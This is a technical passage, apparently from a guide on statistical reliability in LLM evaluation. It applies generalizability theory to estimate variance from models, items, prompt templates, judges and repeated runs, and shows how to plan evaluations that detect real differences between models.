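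Suppose the evaluator tests 10 models on 200 items with 5 templates and runs each combination 3 times, for a total of 30,000 runs. The data should go in a table with one row per run and columns for the model, item, template, run number and score.

The evaluator first computes a mean square for each source of variance. For models, this means averaging each model's 3,000 scores, taking the variance of the ten averages and multiplying it by 3,000. The evaluator calculates the interaction mean squares the same way from cell averages, after subtracting the effects of the facets involved. The mean square for runs is the variance of the three runs in a cell, averaged over all 10,000 cells.

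The expected value of each mean square is the run variance plus a multiple of every component whose subscript includes all the letters of that mean square's source. The multiplier is the number of runs that share one of the component's effects. For example, the multiplier for the model × template component is 600, because each pairing of a model with a template covers 200 items with three runs each.

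| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ | 9 | $\sigma^2_r+3\sigma^2_{mit}+15\sigma^2_{mi}+600\sigma^2_{mt}+3000\sigma^2_m$ | 31.2895 |
| $i$ | 199 | $\sigma^2_r+3\sigma^2_{mit}+15\sigma^2_{mi}+30\sigma^2_{it}+150\sigma^2_i$ | 12.7495 |
| $t$ | 4 | $\sigma^2_r+3\sigma^2_{mit}+600\sigma^2_{mt}+30\sigma^2_{it}+6000\sigma^2_t$ | 3.7495 |
| $mi$ | 1,791 | $\sigma^2_r+3\sigma^2_{mit}+15\sigma^2_{mi}$ | 0.6895 |
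| $mt$ | 36 | $\sigma^2_r+3\sigma^2_{mit}+600\sigma^2_{mt}$ | 0.6895 |
| $it$ | 796 | $\sigma^2_r+3\sigma^2_{mit}+30\sigma^2_{it}$ | 0.1495 |
| $mit$ | 7,164 | $\sigma^2_r+3\sigma^2_{mit}$ | 0.0895 |
| Run | 20,000 | $\sigma^2_r$ | 0.0700 |

These are the values that the mean squares would average over many repetitions of the study. A single study would scatter around them.

The evaluator can solve the equations in order, starting with the run variance, which is 0.070. The three-way interaction is then $(0.0895-0.070)/3=0.0065$. The model × item component is $(0.6895-0.0895)/15=0.040$, and the model × template component is $(0.6895-0.0895)/600=0.001$. These last two effects happen to have the same mean square because $15\times0.040=600\times0.001$.

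The model component takes one more step:

$$\hat\sigma^2_m=\frac{MS(m)-MS(mi)-MS(mt)+MS(mit)}{n_i n_t n_r}=\frac{31.2895-0.6895-0.6895+0.0895}{3000}=0.010$$

Subtracting $MS(mi)$ and $MS(mt)$ removes the two interactions, but it also removes $\sigma^2_r+3\sigma^2_{mit}$ twice. Adding $MS(mit)$ puts one of these back.

### Three coefficients from the same components

The components can answer different questions, depending on which of them count as signal.

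| Question | Signal | Error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| How consistently does one model, under one template, pass some items and fail others? | $\sigma^2_i+\sigma^2_{mi}+\sigma^2_{it}+\sigma^2_{mit}=0.1285$ | $\sigma^2_r=0.0700$ | .65 |
| How well does one run on one item tell models apart? | $\sigma^2_m=0.0100$ | $\sigma^2_{mi}+\sigma^2_{mt}+\sigma^2_{mit}+\sigma^2_r=0.1175$ | .08 |
| How well does one pass over 200 items, with one template, tell models apart? | $\sigma^2_m=0.0100$ | $\sigma^2_{mt}+(\sigma^2_{mi}+\sigma^2_{mit}+\sigma^2_r)/200=0.0016$ | .86 |

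The .65 is the per-task ICC from the previous section. A single answer, with a coefficient of .08, is very weak evidence of which model is better. A leaderboard based on one pass should report the .86, which is calculated by treating the template as a sample from a larger set. The dependability coefficient, whose error term also includes the item, template and item × template components, is .80.

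Model × template variance makes up 63% of the error variance in the .86 coefficient, although it is only 0.5% of the variance of single scores. An evaluator who tested only one template would miss it, because each model's average would include the template's effect on that model. The estimated model variance would rise to 0.011 and the coefficient to .95. That coefficient correctly describes how reproducible the ranking would be on new items with the same template, but it is too high for anyone who might word the prompt differently. The template is a hidden facet here, as the session is in an EEG study with one recording per person.

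### Why some cells need a second run

With one run per cell, the data show only the sum of the three-way interaction $\nu_{mit}$ and the run residual $\nu_{r:mit}$. Suppose a model fails an item under one template and passes it under the other four. It may always fail with that wording, or it may have had an unlucky run. A second run can help distinguish these explanations, because a failure caused by the wording is more likely to recur than one caused by bad luck.

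With single-run data, the table of mean squares has no row for runs, and the row for $mit$ becomes $\sigma^2_{mit}+\sigma^2_r=0.0765$. Every other row contains the same sum, so it cancels when the evaluator solves for the remaining components. The evaluator can therefore still estimate the .08 and the .86 from single runs on several templates, but not the per-task ICC, which could be anywhere from .61, if the whole 0.0765 is run noise, to 1, if none of it is.

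Anand's claim that the noise floor cannot be computed from a single-run design is too strong if "noise floor" means the minimum detectable difference, which Anand reports. With one run per cell, Anand's formula needs only the sum of the highest-order interaction variance and the run-noise variance, and single-run data are enough to estimate that sum. They cannot show how much of it further runs would remove.

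The problem is more serious for an ordinary leaderboard, which has one template and one run per item. The sum then also includes the model × item interaction and comes to 0.1165. About 60% of this is run noise, which more runs would reduce, and the rest shrinks only with more items, but the two parts can't be separated using the leaderboard data. Stanford AIMS Lab simulated this situation and found that the interaction estimate was badly inflated with one trial per cell and approached the true value only with repeated trials.

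Repeating only part of the design may be enough to estimate the run variance. If each of the ten models repeats 40 randomly chosen items once under one template, the evaluator has 400 pairs of runs. The evaluator can then estimate the run variance as half the proportion of pairs that disagree, here with a standard error of about 0.009.

### Three ways to estimate the components

Solving the mean-square equations is the simplest method. *Restricted maximum likelihood* (REML) finds the components that make the observed scores most probable, after allowing for the grand mean also being an estimate. A *Bayesian multilevel model* combines a prior distribution for each component with the data to give a range of plausible values.

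For complete, balanced data, the choice between mean squares and REML hardly matters. In Kishore's simulated example, the two agreed to three decimals.

The evaluator also has to decide which effects to treat as random. Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025), in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, treat every facet as random in the G-study and decide only in the D-study whether to fix one. Messing fits the mixed model by REML with random items and prompts but fixed models and temperatures, because evaluators usually pick models on purpose. That suits his goal of estimating the error of an average score. A reliability coefficient for models, however, requires a model variance component, so models have to be treated as random.

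### Missing runs

Time-outs, API errors and unreadable answers leave gaps in the data, but the mean-square formulas above need the same number of runs in every cell. Henderson's Method 1, from 1953, extends them to unbalanced data by calculating the multipliers from the number of observations in each cell. Smith and Kline (2025), in *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses*, apply it to Henderson's own example, the butterfat yields of 57 cows from four herds. The method assumes that all effects are random, so a fixed facet biases the other estimates. Smith and Kline also quote Brennan's warning that unbalanced data allow many estimators, with no clear basis for choosing the best.

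*GeneralizIT* (2024), which presents a Python package for generalizability theory, notes that some other programs avoid the problem by replacing missing values with a mean, while others delete incomplete records. A substituted mean contains less run noise than a real score, so it makes the run variance look smaller. With deletion, a single time-out would remove a whole model if each model's 3,000 scores form one record.

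REML and Bayesian models use the runs that exist. Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, and no component changed by more than .001. But this is weak evidence about empty cells, because each of Kishore's cells had five runs and a random loss of 3% would almost never empty one.

If the chance that a score is missing depends on the result, no method can correct for the missing scores unless the evaluator models why they are missing. Suppose a model passes an item half the time, and half of its failures time out and leave no score. The recorded pass rate will be 67% instead of 50%. If a time-out means the model did not solve the task, the evaluator should score it as a failure before estimating anything.

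### Negative estimates

Because a mean-square estimate of a variance is a difference between noisy quantities, it can be negative even though a variance cannot. In the worked example, the template component is estimated from only five templates. If the effects are roughly normal, about 6% of such G-studies would give a negative estimate, although the component's true value is 0.0005.

This also happens with real data. Huebner and colleagues analysed 419 texts by schoolchildren, which two raters marked on eight scales. Their published mean squares give the following rater component:

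$$\frac{16.34-0.41-17.15+0.15}{419\times8}=-0.0003$$

The paper reports it as 0.00, which is sensible, since the two raters were about equally severe.

In Smith and Kline's example, the estimated variance is −164 for the interaction between herd and sire (the cows' father) and 2,950 for error. Their tutorial assigns 30% of the variance to the interaction, but that share belongs to the error term, which is 30% of the total when the negative estimate is set to zero.

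The AIMS Foundations software sets negative variance estimates to zero. This is reasonable for a single study, but it makes the average over many studies slightly too high. The usual REML programs keep every estimate at or above zero, and when one component reaches zero they adjust the others to fit. Bayesian models rule out negative values through the prior, so the posterior mean is above zero even for a component whose true variance is zero. With only five templates, the posterior mean can depend noticeably on the prior.

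### Intervals

The precision of a component depends mainly on how many levels of the facet the study includes. For the worked example, approximate 95% intervals, assuming normal effects, are:

| Component | Value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.010 | 0.0046 to 0.036 |
| Template | 0.0005 | 0.00015 to 0.010 |
| Model × template | 0.001 | 0.0006 to 0.0018 |
| Model × item | 0.040 | 0.037 to 0.043 |

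Even 30,000 runs leave the model and template components uncertain, because there are only ten models and five templates. Kishore's study had only three models, and its estimate of 0.077 for the model component has an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends six to ten prompt wordings, since wordings are easier to add than models.

Evaluators usually want an interval for a coefficient, which combines several uncertain components. A Bayesian model makes this easy because it produces thousands of plausible sets of components, and the evaluator computes the coefficient from each set. The AIMS Foundations software offers a similar option without priors. It resamples the models with replacement and re-estimates the components, 2,000 times by default. The items stay the same throughout, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of items.

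*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is a Bayesian framework from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with little data, such as expensive agent tasks with fewer than 20 results each. It uses *partial pooling*, which pulls each model's or task's estimate towards the average of its group, most strongly where there are few data. This makes the estimates more stable, but it can mislead if a model or task really is unusual for its group.

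Luettgau and colleagues also suggest inferring a difference when two intervals do not overlap and equivalence when they overlap fully, but neither rule is reliable. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, a gap of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, but the 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9. Full overlap may only mean that both intervals are wide. It is better to compute the difference between the estimates in each plausible set of values and look at the distribution of those differences.

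Mixed models can also give narrower intervals for accuracy itself. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, describes their use on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. For accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages, at the price of more assumptions. They also separated two tasks that both had average scores of about 83%. Results on the same question were more consistent for word problems about tables than for judging whether arguments were valid, while the table problems differed more from one another in difficulty. (NIST's models work on a transformed scale suited to pass/fail scores, so their components are not directly comparable with those above.)

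### Software and its assumptions about runs

The most flexible of the free tools is lme4 (2026), an R package for mixed models. Adapted from Kishore's code, the formula for the full model is:

```
score ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|item) + (1|template)
          + (1|model:item) + (1|model:template) + (1|item:template)
          + (1|model:item:template)
```

Each term in brackets specifies one variance component. The formula omits the run number, so differences between runs go into the residual, which is correct when runs are nested in cells. With only one run per cell, the evaluator has to drop the last term because its variance can't be separated from the residual.

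*Generalizability Theory in R* (Huebner and Lucht, 2019) drops it for this reason in its example with persons, items and occasions. That version of the formula does not suit evaluations with repeated runs. In the worked example, it would mix part of the three-way interaction into the residual and raise the estimated run variance from 0.070 to about 0.075, overstating the benefit of more runs.

Huebner and Lucht use the R package gtheory, which fits the model with lme4 and then computes the coefficients. According to gtheory's *Apply generalizability theory with R*, the package accepts balanced and unbalanced data.

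| Software | Estimation | Treatment of runs |
|---|---|---|
| lme4 | REML, in R | Nested in cells if the formula omits the run number |
| gtheory | REML through lme4, in R | Same as lme4 |
| aiEvalR | Mixed model through lme4, in R | Crossed in the guide's examples |
| AIMS Foundations | Mean squares, in Python | Repeats within each model × item cell |
| HiBayES | Bayesian, in Python | Independent pass/fail trials |

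The independence assumption in HiBayES is safe only if the model includes an effect for each item. Without one, repeated runs of the same item would count as independent evidence, as they do in the binomial standard error.

The AIMS Foundations software requires at least one score for every model-item pair, but the number of runs per pair may vary. If every pair has only one run, the software sets the run variance to zero but still marks the model × item component as identifiable, even though that component then contains all the run noise.

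The software also has no template facet, so an evaluator might enter the worked example's five templates and three runs as 15 repeats per cell. The estimated model variance would then be 0.0102, close to the true 0.010, but the software would treat the model × template effects as noise that averages out over items. For one pass over 200 items, it would predict a coefficient of .94 instead of .86.

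Stanford AIMS Lab advises judging a term by whether it changes the conclusion, even if it adds little to the statistical model's fit. The model × template term passes this test because including it more than doubles the error variance estimated from the same data for a single-template ranking.

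## Deciding how many items, prompts, judges and runs to collect

A D-study predicts the error of an average score by dividing each variance component by the number of conditions the planned design averages over. Evaluators can therefore compare designs before running them.

### The smallest detectable difference

Suppose each model's score will be the mean over $n'_i$ items and $n'_t$ templates, with $n'_r$ runs per cell. With the same items and templates for every model, only the interactions with the model and the run noise count as relative error:

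$$\sigma^2(\delta)=\frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n'_i}+\frac{\sigma^2_{mt}}{n'_t}+\frac{\sigma^2_{mit}}{n'_i n'_t}+\frac{\sigma^2_r}{n'_i n'_t n'_r}$$

Averaging divides the variance of each effect by the number of separate draws of that effect. A model × item effect stays the same however often the model attempts the item, so only adding items reduces its contribution to the variance of the average. Run noise is new on every attempt, so its variance is divided by the total number of runs across all items.

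The minimum detectable difference, which error alone exceeds about one time in twenty, includes the error of both models:

$$\text{MDD}=1.96\sqrt{2\,\sigma^2(\delta)}$$

For one pass over 200 items with one template, the previous section's invented components give

$$\sigma^2(\delta)=\frac{0.0400}{200}+0.0010+\frac{0.0065}{200}+\frac{0.0700}{200}=0.00158$$

The detectable difference is 11.0 points, even though the coefficient of .86 seems good. The table shows three ways to use a budget five times as large.

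| Items | Templates | Runs per cell | Total runs per model | $E\rho^2$ | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | .86 | 11.0 points |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 1,000 | .88 | 10.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | .90 | 9.3 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | .95 | 6.1 points |

Extra runs and extra items achieve little because neither reduces the model × template variance.

A true difference equal to the MDD is detected only about half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below the MDD as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. That is 15.8 points for the single pass and 8.6 points with five templates.

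Anand recommends reporting the MDD ahead of $E\rho^2$ because the MDD formula does not include the variance between systems, which is estimated from only as many data points as there are systems. In Anand's data, the bootstrap interval for the MDD was about ±7% of its value, while the interval for the system variance exceeded 100%.

### The ceiling with one template

With one template and unlimited items, every error term vanishes except the model × template variance:

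$$E\rho^2\to\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m+\sigma^2_{mt}}=\frac{0.0100}{0.0110}=.91$$

The detectable difference cannot fall below 8.8 points, however many items or runs the evaluator adds.

The formula also gives the best split of a fixed budget between items and templates. With one run per cell, the last two error terms depend only on the total number of runs. The sum of the first two is smallest when $n'_i/n'_t=\sigma^2_{mi}/\sigma^2_{mt}$, which is 40 here. For 1,000 runs, the best split is therefore 200 items and 5 templates, the last design in the table.

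An evaluator can do nearly as well with far fewer runs by giving each item only one template. Suppose 40 of the 200 items use the first template, 40 the second and so on, with the same assignment for every model. This design still averages the model × template variance over five templates, but it needs only 200 runs. The error variance is 0.00078 and the detectable difference is 7.8 points, which is smaller than with 1,000 items and one template, a design that needs five times as many runs.

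Agent benchmarks have a similar source of error in the harness, the program that gives a model its system prompt and tools and runs it step by step. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model × harness effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, close to the 3.2 points of the invented model × template effect. With one harness, the detectable difference therefore cannot fall below 9.7 points. The leaderboard's intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for four pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's intervals also account for variation between tasks and harnesses, and they overlap for all 16 neighbouring pairs. A company committed to one harness can treat it as fixed and ignore the 9.7-point limit.

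### Ceilings for LLM judges

A judge that marks open-ended answers imposes the same kind of limit. Writing $s$ for the system and $j$ for the judge, Anand uses

$$\sigma^2(\delta)=\frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i}+\frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j}+\frac{\sigma^2_{sij}}{n_i n_j}+\frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

The system × judge variance $\sigma^2_{sj}$ is large if some judges favour particular systems. Adding items does not reduce it, so with one judge the coefficient cannot exceed $\sigma^2_s/(\sigma^2_s+\sigma^2_{sj})$.

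Anand measured these components with 42 systems, nine judges and about 350,000 judgments. Each judge scored the same stored answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, so $\sigma^2_e$ is the judge's inconsistency. $\sigma^2_{si}$ includes the noise in a system's own answers, because the system answered each question only once.

The questions came from three public benchmarks and from a set that Anand had screened for large differences between systems. The table shows the highest possible coefficient with one judge, and the number of judges needed to reach .80 with 30 questions. It gives both figures first for all nine judges and then for the six that are current models.

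| Questions | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | .60 | 25 | .80 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | .71 | 7 | .83 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | .79 | 2 | .92 | 1 |
| Screened set | .75 | 2 | .93 | 1 |

The three judges left out of the smaller panel are a deliberately weak model, an older model and a second copy of one of the others, reached through a different service. Anand takes the remaining six as the main panel because nobody would choose the other three as judges. With the six, three of the four ceilings are above .80, and MT-Bench's is just below, at .798. The Arena-Hard figures are the least certain because they rest on only 17 questions. Anyone who quotes a coefficient for a judged benchmark therefore has to state which judges they would accept.

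The estimate that MT-Bench needs 25 judges depends heavily on using only 30 questions. The published variance components are 0.044 for systems and 0.286 for system × item. A coefficient of .80 allows an error variance of a quarter of the system variance, or 0.0110, and with 30 questions the system × item term alone contributes 0.0095. With all 80 MT-Bench questions, that term falls to 0.0036, and about five judges are enough. Anand's advice to add judges before items therefore needs qualifying for very short tests, where using more judges is inefficient.

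Anand also searched for the best split of a fixed number of judgments. On MT-Bench, the best split was 30 questions and 4 judges for 120 judgments, and 108 questions and 10 judges for 1,080. These splits match the rule for items and templates, with a ratio of $\sigma^2_{si}/\sigma^2_{sj}\approx10$. One judgment per cell was best at every total tested.

Improving the judge's instructions can help more than adding judges. When Anand replaced the general scoring guide with MT-Bench's own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the share of variance due to systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. The ceiling rose from .62 to .80, and the number of judges needed with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. Both versions used the same 38 systems, 33 questions and 8 judges.

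Published improvements are often smaller than the error. Anand found 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to the 0–5 scale. All 17 are below the 0.54-point difference detectable with 80 questions and one judge. This threshold treats the judge as a sample from the nine judges. If the claim concerns only the judge used, the system × judge term drops out and the published variance components give a threshold of about 0.25 points, which is still above the median improvement.

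### Pairwise judging

Many benchmarks ask a judge which of two answers is better. Anand compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline model on 24 questions, using four judges, two repetitions and both orders of presentation. Dropping incomplete data left 11 systems. The judges hardly disagreed about which systems were better, so the ceiling for one judge was .986 (interval .934 to 1).

On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The standard deviation of this advantage across systems was 7.3 points, and it reached 25 points for one system, so showing every system's answer first would not make the comparison fair. Judging each pair in both orders removes the bias from the average but takes twice as many judgments.

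Despite the high ceiling, a pairwise benchmark may still be unable to detect small differences. The systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, which is so wide that almost any error looks small in a ratio. Even with both orders, the detectable difference for one judge was 19.1 points with 30 questions and 9.8 points with the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2. The median of 53 published improvements in win rate was 7.0 points, below both of these.

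Anand attributes this to a 7-point effect being small for a few hundred questions, and says that the ceiling is not the obstacle. The published system × judge variance of 0.0011 suggests otherwise. With one judge, that variance keeps the smallest detectable difference at or above $1.96\sqrt{2\times0.0011}$, or 9.2 points, however many questions are used. A second judge would lower this limit to 6.5 points. These figures are rough because they come from only 11 systems and four judges.

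### Errors that judges share

Averaging over judges removes only the errors on which they differ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine on items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent judges would almost never all have failed together. The average correlation between the judges' errors was .391, which makes the panel worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times.391}=2.18$$

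independent judges. At this correlation even an unlimited panel would be worth only $1/.391$, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

These results are consistent with the division by $n_j$ in the D-study formula. Anand checked that division by averaging judges in groups of two and three, and the system × judge variance fell almost exactly as predicted. But if every judge overrates long answers, wordy systems consistently score too high, and this shared error is included in the system variance. Adding judges then raises the coefficient without making the ranking more accurate.

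Anand saw this on a summarization test with expert ratings. Going from 10 articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges raised the coefficient from .71 to .96, but raised the rank correlation with the experts only from .60 to .71. Judges from different model families also disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so a panel from one developer will tend to look more reliable than a mixed one.

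### Designs for absolute scores

A safety benchmark often has to estimate how frequently a chatbot gives unsafe answers rather than rank chatbots. The judges' severity then counts as error, as in the dependability coefficient. Messing studied this case with AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three AI judges rated 141 answers from four chatbots, using five wordings of the judging prompt and eight repetitions.

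Differences in judge severity account for 43.8% of the error variance in the average score. Differences between answers within a hazard category add 20.8%, the item × judge interaction 16.7% and the prompt × judge interaction 12.4%. These are shares of the error in an average, so they are not comparable with the previous section's shares of single-score variance. Repetition noise is large in single judgments but contributes less than 0.5% here because the average includes so many judgments.

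The usual design has one prompt, one judge and no repetition. Messing could reduce the predicted standard error by 9% at the same cost by collecting fewer answers and using more judges. Three prompts and three judges reduced it by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design cost 120 times as much as the usual one and reduced the error by only another 5%.

A severe judge lowers the scores of all four chatbots, so the 43.8% is no reason to distrust their ranking. The ranking can change if judges favour particular chatbots, but Messing's model has no separate term for that. Each item is one chatbot's answer, so the item × judge component includes any such favouritism.

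Messing's second case, the multiple-choice test MMLU, needs no judge. Three models answered 200 questions with four prompt wordings, three temperatures and eight repetitions. Here differences between questions dominate, with 80% of the error variance, and all the prompt terms together contribute 2.7%. (Questions also dominate on a scale designed for pass/fail scores.)

The small prompt share depends on which prompts Messing accepted. Messing excluded a fifth wording because it changed the answer format. It did not ask for a letter as the answer, and many responses were cut off before they gave one. Including this wording and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%.

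Messing then simulated three ways to use a fixed number of calls on MMLU: asking each question three times, asking as many questions as possible once each, and using a D-study to choose what to add. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as following the D-study. With few calls, following the D-study meant adding questions, as in the second method. Once all the available questions were in use, it meant adding prompt wordings, and with many calls this halved the error compared with asking every question once.

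That last gain holds only for accuracy on this pool of questions. Extra prompts would help very little here in estimating how a model would do on new questions of the same kind. The error in that estimate comes mostly from the choice of questions, so averaging over prompts cannot halve it.

Collecting more items without adding judges can also make a reported interval misleading. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, Messing computed ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt. These intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra comparisons narrowed the intervals around the result for that one judge and prompt, which can differ from the average.

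### Comparing models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, the analyst can subtract their scores question by question. This paired comparison removes the difficulty that the models share, and the MDD formula assumes it. Wang measured the noise that remains, for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks, and split it into two parts. *Data noise* comes from the choice of questions and *prediction noise* from generating different answers to the same question. With one template, the corresponding variances per question are

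$$\text{data: }2(\sigma^2_{mi}+\sigma^2_{mit}),\qquad\text{prediction: }2\sigma^2_r$$

In the invented benchmark these are 0.093 and 0.140. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in real comparisons too. Models with similar overall scores tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes most of the data noise.

The effect is large on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a typical pair of models with about 50% accuracy, Wang gives these thresholds for a significant difference:

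| Comparison | One answer per question | Averaged over many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging are much more effective together than alone, because pairing doesn't reduce prediction noise and averaging doesn't remove the differences in difficulty. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was less than half that from prediction noise, so the variance was less than a quarter as large. For two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, the data noise was about a sixth of the prediction noise. Averaging the results of five successive checkpoints raised the difference between these runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

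The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on the sampling temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Wang found that if models average an accuracy of $p$, the total variance of the paired difference on one question is usually close to $p(1-p)$, so the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for $n$ questions. For the invented benchmark this gives 3.2 points, compared with 3.4 from the components. This rule helps when a paper reports only accuracies. It fails for multiple-choice tests on which models score near chance, and it does not include template effects.

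Estimating data noise from a few runs requires the same correction as the per-agent ICC. Omitting the correction causes a larger error for pairs, where the true data noise is small. With five answers per question on MATH500, Wang's uncorrected estimates were off by about 70%, even when the simulation included 2,000 questions. An evaluator who relied on them would underestimate the benefit of further runs.

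Averaging is right for comparing the accuracy of single answers, but some users will combine several answers. If one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another 90%, a majority vote over enough answers brings both close to 100%, so the large difference in single-answer accuracy would make no practical difference.

### Why advice on repeated runs conflicts

Several studies advise against repeating runs. In Kishore's simulated ratings, where models act as judges, five runs of one configuration raised the coefficient from .74 to .78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to .88. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems and found that unlimited repetition would narrow the interval around a model's score by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. But Bjarnason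 and colleagues recommend several runs per task for agents, and Wang recommends averaging over answers for most controlled experiments.

The error formula explains much of the disagreement. It divides the run noise by the total number of runs, however the evaluator spreads them over items and templates. Running a new item therefore reduces run noise as much as repeating an old one, and it also reduces the model × item term. If new items are available at no extra cost, repetition is never the better choice. Repetition becomes worthwhile when items are expensive or used up, or when the evaluator cares only about the items at hand. How much it helps then depends on how large the run noise is relative to the model × item variance.

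Zhou and colleagues' limit of 23% applies to the score of one model, where all differences in item difficulty count as error. A paired comparison removes most of those differences, so run noise makes up a larger share of the remaining error. In the invented benchmark with its template fixed, unlimited runs would narrow the interval for one model's score by 20%, but the interval for a difference between two models by 37%. The 23% limit also reflects Zhou and colleagues' low temperature of 0.3, at which about 80% of their problems had the same result in all five runs.

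Zhou and colleagues also put a price on new items. If acquiring an item costs $c_p$ and one run costs $c_g$, the best number of runs per item for estimating one model's score is

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_w}{\sigma^2_b}\times\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

where $\sigma^2_w$ and $\sigma^2_b$ are the within-item and between-item variances. With their ratio of 0.28, $R^*$ exceeds 1 once an item costs more than about 3.5 runs. But an evaluator can only buy whole runs, and the same cost model shows that a second run pays only when an item costs more than about 7. Five runs are optimal at a cost of about 88.

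An evaluator comparing $M$ models should replace the between-item variance with $\sigma^2_{mi}+\sigma^2_{mit}$ and divide the cost of an item by $M$, because all the models share the item. If each item costs as much as 160 runs and ten models use it, the invented components give $\sqrt{(0.0700/0.0465)\times16}$, or about five runs per item. A laboratory that writes and checks its own difficult tasks may well face such costs.

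Many benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, have a fixed number of items, and an evaluator who has used them all can add only prompt templates or runs. The benefit of extra runs then depends on whether the items are treated as random or fixed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats items as random draws from a larger, unseen population. NIST calls performance on that population *generalized accuracy* and performance on the items used *benchmark accuracy*. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

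The table applies this distinction to the invented benchmark. It shows the smallest detectable difference in points between two models, starting from one pass over 200 items.

| The claim covers... | One pass | Five runs per item | Unlimited runs | 1,000 items, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items and new templates | 11.0 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| New items, same template | 6.7 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
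| Same items, same template | 5.2 | 2.3 | 0 | – |

Five runs per item barely reduce the detectable difference for the broadest claim, but they more than halve it for the narrowest. Wang argues that the narrowest claim is rarely the one people care about. Exceptions are a driving test with published questions, which test takers are meant to learn, and a list of important unsolved problems.

The power calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues belongs in the last row of the table. They use a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes to calculate that detecting an improvement of 2 points with 80% probability takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. The calculation includes only run noise.

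Repeated runs may not be enough to show a 2-point improvement on new programming tasks, because they don't reduce the model × item variance. The run noise in a difference between two single passes is $\sqrt2\times1.5$, or 2.1 points. If the data noise from that variance were a sixth as large, as in Wang's comparison of two related training runs, it would be 0.35 points, and repeated runs could make a 2-point improvement convincing. If it were half as large, it would be 1.06 points, and a 2-point difference would fall just short of significance even after unlimited runs.

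An evaluator needs some repeated runs to find out which case applies. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per item, then spending the rest of the budget on new items. In their data, a pilot on half the problems predicted the benefit of repetition on the other half almost as well as all five runs did. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers a benchmark of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, and uses part of a smaller budget for repeats to measure the run noise. If the evaluator does not need to cover every task, the paper's method can also skip a random subset and repeat the remaining tasks more often.

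For a fixed set of items, the runs need not be spread evenly. A task that an agent always passes needs no repetition, while one that it passes half the time needs a lot. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) applies the classical rule known as Neyman allocation, in which the number of runs on each task is proportional to the standard deviation of its results. Compared with equal allocation, this multiplies the run-noise variance of the overall score by

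$$\frac{(\text{average standard deviation})^2}{\text{average variance}}$$

For the earlier Agent A, which passed 90% of its tasks every time and the rest half the time, the ratio is $0.05^2/0.025=0.1$, so ideal allocation would remove 90% of the variance. For the Sonnet 5.5 results on physics-engineering tasks, the reduction is about 58%.

The evaluator has to estimate the standard deviations from a pilot. With two pilot runs per task, a task that the agent passes half the time has a 50% chance of giving the same result twice, which would make it appear to have no noise. Every task should therefore get some further runs, whatever the pilot shows. The evaluator should also decide how much weight the pilot results get in the final score before seeing them, because choosing the weight afterwards can bias the score.

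## What published studies assign to model, prompt and run

An evaluator who cannot run a pilot study may want to borrow variance components from published studies, but those studies seem to disagree. Prompts account for 36% of the variance in one analysis and 4% in another, and the share for repeated runs ranges from under 1% to about a third. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in study design. Interpreting a published variance table therefore requires knowing which factors the researchers crossed, what they repeated with nothing changed, and which effects are included in the residual because the design could not separate them.

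### One run variance, four shares

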